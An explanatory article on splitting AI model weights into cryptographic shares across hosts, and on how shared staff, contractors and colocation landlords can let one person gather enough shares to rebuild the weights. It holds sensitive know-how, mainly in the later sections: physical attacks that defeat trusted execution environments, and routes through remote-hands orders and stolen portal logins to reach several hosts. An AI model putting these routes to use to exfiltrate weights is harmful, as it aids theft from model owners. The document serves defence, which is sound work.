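# Shared staff, subcontractors and colocation sites among hosts that hold shares of AI model weights

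## How weights are split between hosts, and why the hosts must be independent

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large language model, and anyone who copies them has the model. This creates a risk for a developer who runs a model on rented servers, because the host (the company whose machines do the computing) can normally read whatever those machines process. The developer may be able to avoid this risk by using cryptography to split the weights into pieces called shares and giving each share to a different host. The hosts then run the model together without any of them seeing the weights. A single share looks like random noise, and the weights can be reconstructed only by combining a certain number of shares, called the threshold.

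Splitting the weights protects them only if nobody collects enough shares to reconstruct them. Researchers call this the non-collusion assumption. It is a claim about companies and people, so it can't be proved mathematically. A proof can show that too few shares reveal nothing, but not that two hosting companies use different repair contractors. As far as public records show, no developer serves a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in this way, so evidence about links between hosts has to come from analogous fields such as cloud hosting, banking, intelligence work and cryptographic key management.

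### One weight, three shares

Suppose one weight is 7 and all sums are modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer (the party that makes the shares, normally the model's owner) picks two random numbers from 0 to 10, say 3 and 9. These add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the third share must be 6 to bring the total to 7. Host A receives 3, host B 9 and host C 6. Anyone with all three shares can add them to get 18 and take the remainder, which is 7.

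Someone who has A's and B's shares but not C's cannot work out the weight. The two known shares come to 1, and the missing one could be anything from 0 to 10. If it is 0, the weight is 1. If it is 6, the weight is 7, and if it is 10, the weight is 0. Each possible weight matches exactly one value of the missing share. The dealer drew 3 and 9 at random and was equally likely to draw them whatever the weight was, so seeing them gives no reason to favor any value. The same is true for someone who has only A's and C's shares, or only B's and C's. More computing power would not help an attacker, because two shares contain no information about the weight.

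With this method, additive secret sharing, an attacker needs all three shares to reconstruct the weights and learns nothing about them from only two.

A real system repeats the procedure for every weight, with fresh random numbers and a far larger modulus. Weights are usually fractions, so the system first scales them up and rounds them to whole numbers, as *PrivPy* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2018) does for machine learning on split data.

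If every share is required, losing one makes the others useless. A 2-of-3 threshold avoids this. One way to build it is to give each host two of the same three numbers, so that A gets 3 and 9, B gets 9 and 6, and C gets 6 and 3. Each host still lacks one number and learns nothing about the weight, but any two hosts together hold all three. The weights now survive the loss of any one host, but a thief needs to rob only two hosts instead of three.

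Adding hosts does not necessarily make the weights harder to steal. PrivPy uses four servers, and any two of them can rebuild the secret. Its designers added the fourth server to avoid some preparatory computation, so it made the system faster but added no protection against theft. The difficulty of theft depends less on the number of hosts than on how many shares are needed to rebuild the weights and how many people can reach that many shares.

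### Running the model without assembling it

The hosts answer a user's question with secure multi-party computation (MPC), a set of techniques for computing with the weights without pooling the shares, so no host ever holds all the weights. A language model's computation consists mostly of additions and multiplications. To add hidden numbers, each host adds up its own shares, and the results are valid shares of the total. Multiplying two hidden numbers x and y also requires shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers s and t and of their product st. *SEDML* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method for two servers. The servers reveal to each other only the differences e = x − s and f = y − t, which look random because s and t are random. Each server then works out its own share of the product from the identity xy = ef + sf + te + st. Other steps, such as the softmax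 function that turns a model's scores into proportions, take many more rounds of messages. The user splits the prompt into shares before sending it and adds up the shares of the answer that come back.

All this messaging makes the computation slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems that run language models and related models under cryptographic protection. The largest conventional model in the audit had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. One system that divides the work among three servers took 164 seconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion weights. Scaled up in proportion to model size, that is about 27 minutes per token at 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours at 405 billion. An unprotected model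 of 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token. *SecureRouter* (2026) reports that even BERT-base, a small and old language model, slows from under one second to more than 60 seconds.

Designs that do more of the work beforehand answer faster. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) used two servers to pass 64 tokens through a Llama model of 8 billion weights in 10.6 seconds. The pass used up 160 gigabytes of key material, which the servers can't reuse. These figures don't include the work of hiding the weights, because FuseFSS treats them as public by default and protects only the user's input. *Beyond Latency* (2026) notes that a service can sometimes do preparation while nobody is waiting, but that the preparation still uses energy.

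Most of this research also addresses a different problem, usually that a user does not trust the company running the model. Das and colleagues therefore define model privacy as hiding the weights from the client, and in the ordinary client-server design the server has the full weights. They class only six of the 62 systems as multi-server, and another six as relying on a helper. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) is closer to the arrangement described here. It describes how a hospital, for example, can place a diagnostic model with two cloud companies without either company being able to read it. But the models it covers are decision trees, which are far smaller than language models.

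Unsurprisingly, the technique is still confined to research. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed eight cryptographic protocols for running language models and found that nobody had evaluated any of them on a production service. A developer who wants to keep weights from a host can use a trusted execution environment (TEE) with much less overhead. This processor feature encrypts memory in use and reports which code is running. Zhou and colleagues put its overhead on recent Nvidia chips below 7% for most queries, though they note that researchers have long known of attacks on such hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls TEEs the only viable protection for language models at present.

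MPC's slowness also matters for independence, because it increases with the distance between hosts. For BERT-large, another small model, Ma and colleagues project 8.5 seconds per run when a fast local network joins the two servers and 23.4 seconds over a longer-distance link. A developer who did adopt the method would have a reason to choose hosts close to each other, perhaps in the same building. Those hosts are probably also the most likely to share a landlord and technicians.

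### Why researchers expect hosts to keep apart

Papers that depend on separate hosts tend to justify the assumption in a sentence or two. Gao and colleagues argue that cloud providers are mostly well-established businesses with little incentive to risk their reputations. In *MORSE*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that competition deters either provider from revealing its share first, because the other could use it as evidence of a data leak, invoke privacy law and take over its customers.

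PrivPy argues that a customer can find the few independent clouds it needs because the number of independent, competing clouds is growing. Li and Zhang suggest Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as two organizationally independent providers, "making collusion unlikely in practice."

*Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011) gives a longer list of reasons why parties might not collude. Collusion may be infeasible or too costly, or physical means, the law or conflicting interests may prevent it. Independent attackers may also lack the capacity or the opportunity to break into the same system. *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this list to justify a document-search service that runs on two servers.

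Ming and colleagues also give two products as examples. The messaging service Signal protects a recovery system with secure hardware from different manufacturers, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase divides control between its own server and the user's device. Both are real deployments, but they provide little evidence about hosts. As the paper describes it, Signal's precaution guards against a flaw in one manufacturer's hardware and does not address who operates the machines. Coinbase's second party is the customer, who is unlikely to share a maintenance contractor with the exchange.

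Suppose two shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, and a technician's employer services machines for both host A and host B. The technician copies A's share on one visit and B's on another. How much do the published reasons help in this case?

Reputation gives both companies a motive to behave well, and both have done so. The mechanism that Deng and colleagues describe never starts, because neither host has shown the other anything or gained evidence against a competitor. Companies that compete for customers can still use the same firm to repair their servers, so a larger choice of clouds helps only if the clouds also use different contractors.

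Kamara and colleagues list physical barriers and the law among the reasons why participants will not collude. Physical barriers could stop a technician, and the law can punish individuals as well as companies. But locked doors at hosts A and B will not stop a technician who has a pass to both. Criminal law would deter the technician in the same way if a single host held the complete weights, so it cannot provide the extra safety that splitting them was meant to add.

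The remark about independent attackers is the only one that does not concern the companies' decisions. Its example is malware spreading through a network on one side and a dedicated attacker on the other. This is the right kind of consideration, but it assumes that no single attacker can get into both systems, when a shared contractor can.

A host that worries about its reputation will vet its staff and watch its suppliers, which makes each individual theft harder. It has less reason to check whether other hosts use the same people and suppliers. Host A can run a background check on a technician who also works for host B and find nothing wrong, because working for both is legal and may well be a sign of experience. A also has no obvious right to see B's list of contractors. Two hosts can therefore both have good security and still share a technician or contractor.

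### Collusion and common reach

Two events can defeat the threshold. One is collusion, in which hosts agree to pool their shares. The other is common reach, in which one outsider or employee obtains several shares without any host agreeing to it. The reach of a person or firm is the set of hosts whose shares they could obtain, so a technician with access to A and B has a reach of two hosts.

Kamara and colleagues observe that most earlier work on MPC implicitly assumed that all dishonest participants collude with each other. A proof under that assumption also covers a single attacker who controls several hosts, whether the hosts volunteered their shares or somebody took them, provided that the attacker stays below the threshold. The technician who quietly copies a disk even resembles the standard "semi-honest" attacker in this literature, who lets the protocol run correctly and tries to learn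 from the data they see. The weak point is the informal argument that the attacker will stay below the threshold, because that argument covers only agreements between companies.

Collusion and common reach call for different precautions. A contract that forbids hosts to exchange shares, with a large penalty for doing so, is a sensible defense against collusion. It has no effect on common reach, which a model owner can reduce only by finding out who has access at each host and changing those arrangements. Collusion also requires people at two companies to know about it, and any of them might talk. After a theft through common reach, A's records may show one authorized maintenance visit and B's records another, weeks apart, and neither looks suspicious until someone compares the names.

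An employee of A and an employee of B might conspire without their employers' knowledge, so it helps to think in terms of risk groups. A risk group is a set of people or firms who together can obtain enough shares to recover the weights. If two shares are enough, the two conspiring employees form a risk group of two, and the technician who services both hosts is a risk group of one, able to act without anyone else's agreement.

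## How to count the people who can reach enough shares

A model owner can look for risk groups with a table that has a row for each person or firm with any access to a host's machines and a column for each host. The owner marks a cell if that access would let the person or firm obtain that host's share, so the marks in a row show which shares they can reach.

The hosts can't easily draw up this table themselves. In the two-cloud design that Li and Zhang describe, neither cloud has to know that the other is involved. This makes it harder for them to collude, but it also means that neither could notice that both use the same technician.

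### Which kinds of access yield a share

Many people can enter a data center without being able to take anything useful out of it, so the owner needs a rule for what access earns a mark. It helps to separate five grades of access: entering the building, touching the server, logging in as an administrator, deploying code and holding keys. Having one doesn't imply having the others; an engineer who deploys code, for example, may never have been near the building.

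The closest published guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, which sets out five levels of security for AI developers. It deals with complete copies of the weights, but most of its precautions would work the same way for a share.

The size of a share matters for every grade. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research secrets. A share is too large to leak that way. A share of a model with 70 billion weights, stored as 64-bit numbers, takes up 560 gigabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, but a thief still has to make the copy and get it out.

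A guard or cleaner who can walk past the servers but can't open the locked racks can't reach the share, so they get no mark, although they could let in someone more skilled. From its third security level, which it designed to stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND calls for data centers to be guarded or locked at all times and regularly swept for unauthorized devices.

Physical access to the server is more serious. A technician who replaces a failed drive takes the old one away, and if the host didn't encrypt it, the technician may get the share or a large part of it. Disk encryption prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere. If the server stores the key so that it can restart unattended, a technician who removes the whole machine gets both the drive and the key. The share also has to be in memory while the host computes with it, and someone with the right tools and enough time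 alone with the server might read it there. A TEE makes this much harder, though not impossible.

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read every file and the memory of every program. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the running machine has already unlocked the drives. An administrator therefore gets a mark unless something else blocks that access, such as a TEE or the restricted software interface that RAND recommends for anyone who works with weights. RAND's fourth level adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, 560 gigabytes would take six and a half days to copy. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective. The limits would be especially awkward here, because the hosts have to send each other large amounts of data to run the model.

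Deploying code can give someone a share even if the host uses a TEE. The program that runs the model handles the share, so anyone who can change the program can make it send the share elsewhere. A TEE reports which code is running, but someone has to decide which versions are acceptable. An engineer who can both write a version and approve it gets a mark. If the rules require a second person's approval, which RAND calls multiparty authorization, neither person gets a mark alone, and the two share a joint row that counts as two people.

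Holding keys usually works in the same way. The key to an encrypted drive is useless without the drive's contents, so the keyholder needs a partner unless they can also get a copy of the contents, for example from a backup. An exception is when a dealer saves storage and network traffic by generating a host's random numbers from a short key instead of sending them all. Anyone with that key, which is only a few dozen characters long, can regenerate the whole 560-gigabyte share. The dealer can't do this for every host, because at least one share has to be calculated to make the total correct, but it can do it for all the others.

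### The smallest risk group

Suppose hosts A, B and C hold one share each and a thief needs all three shares. Each host has one administrator. One maintenance technician works on the servers at A and B, and another works on those at B and C. None of the hosts encrypts its drives. An engineer at the model owner deploys code to all three hosts without needing anyone's approval. A security guard has a pass to all three buildings but can't open the racks.

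| Person | Grade of access | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's administrator | Logs in as administrator | Share | – | – |
| B's administrator | Logs in as administrator | – | Share | – |
| C's administrator | Logs in as administrator | – | – | Share |
| A–B technician | Touches the server | Share | Share | – |
| B–C technician | Touches the server | – | Share | Share |
| Owner's engineer | Deploys code | Share | Share | Share |
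| Security guard | Enters the building | – | – | – |

The term "risk group" comes from research on cloud outages. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) uses it for a set of components whose simultaneous failure would take a service down. The size of the smallest risk group is the number of people an attacker would have to recruit, trick or impersonate.

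The engineer can reach enough shares alone. Without the engineer, it takes two people, either the two technicians, who cover all three hosts between them, or one technician and the administrator of the host that technician doesn't visit. Whoever designed this arrangement presumably had the three administrators in mind and would have said it took three people.

To fix this, the owner has to change both deployment approvals and technician access. Suppose the owner requires two people besides the engineer to approve every deployment. With only one approver, that person and the engineer could still reach all three hosts. The owner then bars the A–B technician from B. The smallest risk group still has two members, because the B–C technician needs only one partner who can reach A. The count returns to three only when each technician works at a single host.

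If the threshold is lowered so that any two of the three shares are enough, the same table shows that each technician can recover the weights alone, even though the design is meant to require two people. Extra approvals for the engineer's deployments would still leave the minimum at one person.

Each firm needs its own row. If the two technicians work for the same firm, it can reach A, B and C if a manager there can assign staff to jobs or an intruder can copy the firm's login credentials. The owner should count people and firms separately, because access through one firm might take a single manager acting alone or a dozen employees who all have to keep quiet.

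### The same problem in access-control theory

Computer scientists have studied this kind of count under the name separation of duty. The idea is much older than computers, and banks and armies know it as the two-man rule: no one person should be able to complete a sensitive task. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, a paper that they first presented in 2004, give a formal condition. Suppose a task requires the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and the policy is that it should take at least k users. The system is safe if, for every choice of k − 1 users,

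perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}.

No group of fewer than k users may jointly hold all the permissions. The paper's example is a company that wants at least three people involved in ordering goods, checking the invoice, confirming delivery and paying. If Alice can confirm delivery and pay, and Bob can order and check invoices, the two of them can do all four tasks, so the company's policy fails.

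The condition applies to split weights if each permission is the ability to obtain one host's share. If a thief needs every share, the condition holds for k exactly when the smallest risk group has at least k members. If fewer shares are enough, the owner needs several policies at once, which the paper's definitions allow. For a threshold of two out of three, the owner would write a separate policy for each pair of hosts (A and B, A and C, and B and C).

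Li and colleagues proved that checking the condition is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that it is easy to show a system is unsafe once someone names a group that violates the condition, but no known method can always quickly find such a group or rule one out. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether a fixed number of sets from a collection can together include every element. The table of reach is already a problem of this kind, with hosts as the elements and the hosts each person can reach as a set.

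This hardly matters with three hosts, because the running time of a simple search grows exponentially only in k, and k can't usefully exceed the number of hosts. The owner can check that no one can act alone by reading each row once, and that no two people can act together by comparing every pair. Even 1,000 people make only 499,500 pairs, which a computer can go through almost instantly. Many rows will also be identical, since three hosts allow only seven non-empty combinations of marks, so the owner could first sort people into seven groups.

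Organizations with many interlocking permissions can face a harder problem. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a related safety check for a newer access-control model and proved that, under mild assumptions, it is also coNP-complete. They found an algorithm much faster than brute force, but it ran close to its worst case on real-world examples. An owner with only a few hosts will find it harder to learn who belongs in the table than to do the computation.

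A simpler approach would be to bar anyone from working at two hosts. Li and colleagues show that a computer can check rules of this type efficiently, because they concern one person at a time. But they warn against confusing the rule with its purpose, since a rule against combining roles achieves nothing if a single role carries every permission. For example, a ban on technicians working at two hosts would not affect the owner's engineer, because deploying the model to all three hosts is one job.

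### How much a shared link adds to the risk

The size of the smallest risk group doesn't show how likely a theft is, but the owner can estimate that with a simple formula from reliability engineering. The formula is for common-cause failures, in which a single event knocks out several parts that were supposed to fail separately. Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of such failures for decades.

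Let p be the probability that an attacker obtains one particular host's share within a year by a route that involves only that host. If there are n hosts, the attacker needs every share and the routes are independent, the probability of getting them all is pⁿ. Now add a contractor who can reach every host, and let q be the probability that the attacker gets all the shares through the contractor. Either this happens, or it doesn't and the attacker has to succeed at each host separately:

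risk = q + (1 − q)pⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 3, the risk without the contractor is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. Adding a contractor with q = 0.02 raises it to about 0.0201, or one in 50.

If any two of three shares are enough, the attacker can succeed at exactly two hosts or at all three, so the probability of getting enough shares is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ instead of pⁿ.

| Shares needed | Risk without shared contractor | Risk with shared contractor | Increase |
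|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.000125 | 0.0201 | About 160 times |
| Any two of three | 0.00725 | 0.0271 | About 3.7 times |

These probabilities are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured p or q for hosts that hold shares of a model.

The contractor adds about two percentage points of risk in both cases, but the relative increase is much larger under the stricter threshold because its risk started much lower. Before the contractor arrived, requiring all three shares instead of two cut the risk by a factor of 58. Now it cuts the risk by a factor of only about 1.3. The owner has lost most of the benefit of the stricter threshold but still has its drawbacks, such as the model becoming unusable if any one host is lost.

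But a link must cover more hosts to defeat a stricter threshold. Suppose the contractor serves only A and B. If two shares are enough, the risk is still 0.0271, because the contractor can reach both shares. If the attacker needs all three, they must also break into C, and the risk is (q + (1 − q)p²) × p, or about 0.0011. That is nine times the risk with no contractor, but far below one in 50.

Adding hosts would not help much if they all used the same contractor. Adding a fourth host and requiring all four shares would reduce the risk only from 0.0201 to 0.0200, and no number of extra hosts could reduce it below q. Halving q would nearly halve the risk. The owner would need to reduce q to about one in 8,000 to keep the contractor from more than doubling the original risk.

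The formula probably understates the risk of theft. Machine parts fail by accident, but a thief looks for the easiest way in, and a contractor who can reach every share is an obvious target. Break-ins at separate hosts may not be independent either, since an attacker who finds a flaw in one host's software can try it at another.

### Unequal access, detection and time

A mark in the table is all or nothing, so an administrator who logs in every day gets the same mark as a technician who comes once a year under escort, although the administrator has many more opportunities to steal a share. The size of the smallest risk group also doesn't show how many such groups there are. If 40 people could each reach all three shares, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing them in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 3.9%. With one such person it would be 0.1%, yet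 the smallest risk group has one member in both cases.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that complete copies of the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with authorized access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. When the weights are split into shares, the owner can start by cutting access for the people who can reach enough shares to recover them. Thirty administrators who can each reach only host A cannot recover the weights, even if they conspire.

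The formula also leaves out the chance of catching a thief partway through. Suppose someone steals from A, then B, then C, and each of the first two thefts has a 30% chance of being discovered before the next one. The thief then finishes undetected 49% of the time. Detection helps only if the host tells the owner and the owner replaces the shares before the thief has enough of them. Discovering the last theft doesn't help, because nobody can take the weights back. The owner's engineer might avoid these delays by sending the same malicious update to all three hosts at once. RAND's fourth level includes a compulsory delay for review, which could give someone time to notice the update.

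Finally, the table shows access at a single moment, but a thief can collect shares over time. Li and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which Bob places an order, loses permission to order and then gains permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, a technician could copy A's share in March, change jobs and copy B's in June. The owner should therefore keep old marks in the table for as long as the shares behind them remain usable. Time also raises the risk from separate break-ins. If each host has a 5% annual chance of theft and the shares stay the same for three years, the chance of losing a given share rises to about 14%. The chance of losing all three rises to about 0.29%, which is 23 times the one-year figure, even without a shared contractor.

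## Colocation operators and the technicians who work on many tenants' servers

A host can own all its servers but keep them in a data center run by a colocation operator, a company that rents space to several tenants and supplies them with power and cooling. The operator also provides guards and technicians, some of whom work for outside firms. If hosts A and B rent from the same operator, the table of reach needs a row for the operator and one for each technician who works on both hosts' servers.

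### Who controls what in a shared building

The operator controls the building's shell, power and cooling, and the tenant owns its servers. Who controls the rest depends on the contract. A large tenant usually rents a cage, a fenced area with its own door. A smaller tenant rents a cabinet, a lockable cupboard for servers, in a room it shares with others.

Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments* describes the options at one of the largest operators. By default, Equinix manages the lock on the cage door and the badges that open it, and keeps a camera inside the cage, pointed at the door. A tenant can add its own card reader, but that reader can't open the door independently, and the tenant has to give Equinix two cards. A tenant that wants sole control can ask Equinix to remove its devices so that the tenant can use its own system, though Equinix keeps the right to enter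 in an emergency. Tenants in shared rooms have less choice, because Equinix must manage any electronic lock they put on a cabinet.

Technicians at the site also install cross-connects, the cables that link a tenant's equipment to another tenant or to a network company. *Equinix* (Zugnoni 2019), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, advised tenants to choose the exact ports themselves and to trust their own records over the technician's. Someone who taps a cross-connect between two hosts would see mostly random-looking numbers. The dealer's original delivery of a share is more sensitive, because anyone who copied that traffic would have the share unless the dealer had encrypted it.

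| Part of the site | Who usually controls it | What control gives against a share |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, power, cooling | Operator | Can shut the host down but can't read anything |
| Cage door and badges | Operator, or the tenant by special order | A way to the servers |
| Cameras | Operator; the tenant can apply to add its own | Can record a visit or fail to |
| Cross-connects | Operator installs them | Little, if the traffic is encrypted |
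| Servers | Tenant, with the operator's technicians on request | Depends on whether the machine is running and how the host protects it |

### One repair order, from ticket to finished job

Colocation operators rent out their technicians' labor as a service called remote hands. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists the jobs its technicians do inside tenants' cages, including replacing disk drives and memory, running cables, restarting servers and moving equipment. *Remote Hands*, from the North American operator Cologix, adds swapping removable media and typing commands at a console.

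If a drive fails in one of host A's servers at an Equinix site and A's nearest engineer is in another city, A can order help from the technicians on site. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* explains the procedure. An employee of A with permission to place orders logs in to the customer portal, picks the type of job and selects the building, cage and cabinet. The employee describes the work, names a technical contact, chooses a time slot and can attach up to five files for the technicians, such as a photograph of the failed drive.

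The order then joins a queue. According to Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs*, most requests take one technician. The technician goes to the cage, swaps the drive and logs the time, which Equinix bills in half-hour units. A's engineer can exchange messages with the technician during the job and, at some sites, watch by video. Afterward A receives a satisfaction survey.

A can also order a log of who entered its cage. But the log comes from the operator and covers only A's space, so a model owner would also need B's log to spot a technician who had visited both.

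Some technicians will probably work on both hosts' equipment even if nobody arranges it. Fairygodboss' *Data Center Customer Operations Technician II*, a reposted Equinix job advertisement, describes a fairly junior technician who works through a queue of orders and installs basic customer equipment. As an invented example, suppose 12 such technicians take jobs at random from one queue, and hosts A and B each place ten orders a year. Each technician has a 58% chance of working for A at least once and the same chance of working for B, so about a 34% chance of working for both. On average, about four of the 12 would handle both hosts' equipment in a year. Busier hosts or a smaller team would produce more overlap.

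Neither moving cables nor replacing a properly encrypted drive needs a mark in the table. Whether typing at a console needs one depends on who has logged in. A login screen gives the technician very little access, but if A's engineer has left an administrator's session open, the technician has an administrator's access until somebody closes it. An earlier version of the Equinix ordering page offered a trial service of this kind, in which a technician worked on a laptop in the tenant's cage during a video call. The tenant can supervise through the call if someone who understands the commands is watching.

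### A cloud company and its neighbors

Large cloud companies also rent data center space from landlords. A fire in Paris in April 2023 made one such arrangement unusually visible to outsiders. Google Cloud (2023) reported that a cooling pipe had leaked in a building used by its europe-west9 region, in a part that Google did not occupy. The water reached a battery room and led to a fire, and the fire department ordered the power off.

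Google did not name its landlord in the report. The Stack's *Fire, water, hit Google Cloud in Paris* (2023) identified the owner and operator as Global Switch, adding that cloud providers often rent racks in colocation sites. Global Switch told Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, that a fire at one of the two data centers on its Paris campus had affected "a number of customers." It did not name them, so the case confirms that a major cloud provider shared a landlord with other customers, but not that a rival cloud provider was among them.

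The fire also exposed a mistake that a model owner could easily repeat. Google's management systems in the region depended on a database called Spanner, which kept three copies of its data there and needed two of them to work. Google had meant to put one copy in each of the region's three buildings, but two were in the building that lost power. Those two were in different clusters of machines, so they might have looked separate to anyone who checked only the clusters. Many services across the region failed, and Google Cloud began auditing every region for the same error.

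A model owner with a 2-of-3 threshold would be just as exposed as Google was in Paris if two of its hosts were in the same building, although the owner's risk would be leaked shares, whereas Google lost copies and had nothing stolen. Google made the mistake of sharing a building with its own machines, whose locations it knew. A model owner would have to rely on what each host disclosed about its address and landlord, and a region named after a city reveals neither.

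Such arrangements continue. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a brief voltage drop in the utility's supply caused an outage of almost 15 hours in another European zone that July, and that "the data center provider" made the repair.

### Stolen portal logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

An outsider might reach many tenants remotely, through the operator's computers. In February 2023, the security firm Resecurity reported that hackers had obtained email addresses and passwords for the customer-support websites of two large Asian operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants’ Logins for Data Centers* (2023) put the number of affected customers at about 2,000. CPO Magazine reported that 1,210 of the customer records came from STT GDC.

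The stolen data included logins belonging to Alibaba, Amazon, Huawei and Microsoft, according to The Columbian's version of the Bloomberg story. All four sell cloud services, and all had accounts with at least one of two operators. This shows that competing cloud companies can depend on the same colocation operators, though it doesn't show that any two of them shared a building.

Resecurity said it had infiltrated the hacking group and learned that the hackers had logged in to at least five customers' accounts. One belonged to China's main platform for trading foreign exchange and debt, and the other four to organizations in India. It is unclear what, if anything, the hackers did with the rest of the logins.

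The operators gave different accounts. GDS told Bloomberg that hackers had breached a customer-support website in 2021. STT GDC said it had found no evidence that its portal was compromised. It also said it had noticed no data loss, according to *Singapore data centre says no data loss discovered* (Dissent, 2023). According to CPO Magazine, China's computer emergency team received a report on January 24, 2023, and affected customers then had to change their passwords. This was more than a year after the breach that GDS acknowledged.

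Support portals can control who enters a colocation building. EdgeConneX customers use portal tickets to request remote hands and to authorize people to enter a site. Equinix's *Support and Feedback* directs customers to one portal for both cage access and repair orders. Someone with A's and B's logins from a stolen database might therefore try to send a technician, or an accomplice, to both hosts' servers. The operator can make this harder by requiring a second form of identification at login and by confirming unusual orders with a contact already on file, instead of one named in the order.

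None of the reports describes anyone using the stolen logins to enter a cage, so the case is evidence only about the first step. The thieves sought more than passwords for support sites. SC Media lists remote-management systems among the sources of the stolen data, and an intruder who controls those systems may not need a technician.

Using different colocation operators protects only partly against this kind of theft. Resecurity, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, described a US-based customer of one of the affected operators. Credentials collected from that customer's IT staff also opened the customer portal of another data center. The same could happen to a model owner if one firm's staff held portal accounts for two hosts.

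### What hands-on access gives

Disk encryption protects the share on a server that is switched off. A share on a running server is harder to protect and depends on a TEE. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, makes a similar distinction. Using the technology doesn't require trusting data-center technicians who handle hardware that isn't running, but it does require trusting whoever physically hosts the running machine not to attack the chips or the connections between them.

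Asad and colleagues point out that this trusted party is typically the same company that runs the cloud's software. In a colocation building, one company may run the software while the staff of another, the landlord, can open the cage. The model owner then has to trust a landlord it has no contract with.

In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat some widely used trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) prices the equipment for some of these attacks at under $1,000. The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that its technology is not meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. SecurityWeek reported that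 the work also undermined the checks that prove an Nvidia GPU is running in protected mode, because those checks rely on the Intel and AMD processors.

AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated limits require. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a different weakness that also needed physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra layer of defense. But in September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another physical attack on Intel and AMD processors. Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026) describes a more fundamental change to the silicon, although it seems to concern AMD's Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not the processors in rented servers.

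A TEE is still worth having because it stops a technician with ordinary tools. It lowers q, the risk from a shared technician in the earlier formula, but not to zero. A technician willing to bring special equipment keeps their mark.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that this attack is harder in tightly guarded data centers because an outsider can't get close enough to a machine to fit a device. That is true of outsiders, but the operator's technicians are already allowed inside, and a repair order gives them a reason to open the server.

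Rezabek and colleagues address a related gap, which is that a TEE's report proves which code is running but not where. A dishonest host could therefore run the share on a machine in an unguarded room. Their system adds a second proof, from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, and links the two so that both must come from the same physical machine. A model owner could use this to check that a share was still on the cloud provider's equipment. The owner would still rely on the provider's physical security, which the researchers justify by the damage an attack would do to the provider's reputation. As with the hosts themselves, that argument doesn't cover a technician acting alone.

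### Keeping the landlord below the threshold

The cheapest precaution is for each host to have its own cage and locks, which keep out other tenants and make casual entry by the operator's staff harder. The operator still has a right to enter in an emergency, so the host should also have its own camera and an alarm that alerts its own staff.

Equinix offers a two-person rule by custom order, under which the door opens only after two people present their credentials within a set time. If both A and B adopt it, a technician can no longer enter either cage alone. Two technicians from the same operator can still enter together, so the smallest risk group grows from one person to two but still involves only one firm. The rule as described also applies only to opening the door, so one of the two could then leave the other alone in the cage.

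*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a nonprofit task force, proposes stricter rules for the highest of RAND's five security levels. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times in any area with access to the weights. Everyone without the top internal clearance, including vendors, would need a continuous escort and a log of what they did. Entrances would have two interlocking doors so that nobody could slip in behind someone else. A host could apply the escort rule in a rented cage by sending its own employee to every repair, but it would lose much of the convenience of remote hands, which exist to save its staff the trip. As a compromise, it could keep spare servers running and leave failed ones for a single escorted visit each month.

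Tamper-evident seals on server cases can't stop a theft, but they are more useful for a share than for a complete copy of the weights, because the owner may still have time to replace the shares after one is stolen. Someone from the host has to inspect the seals, because the operator's technicians are among the people whose tampering the seals are meant to reveal.

A host could also lease a whole building to avoid having neighbors, but the landlord may use the same technicians in another host's building nearby. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* call for security staff to take part before a company signs a lease, and to consider current and future neighbors. At that stage, a model owner also needs to find out who the other hosts' landlords are. Choosing different operators in the same city would give the hosts separate landlords without adding much delay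 to the computation.

The hosts may not all have to move. If a thief needs all three shares, A and B can keep the same landlord as long as C has an unconnected one.

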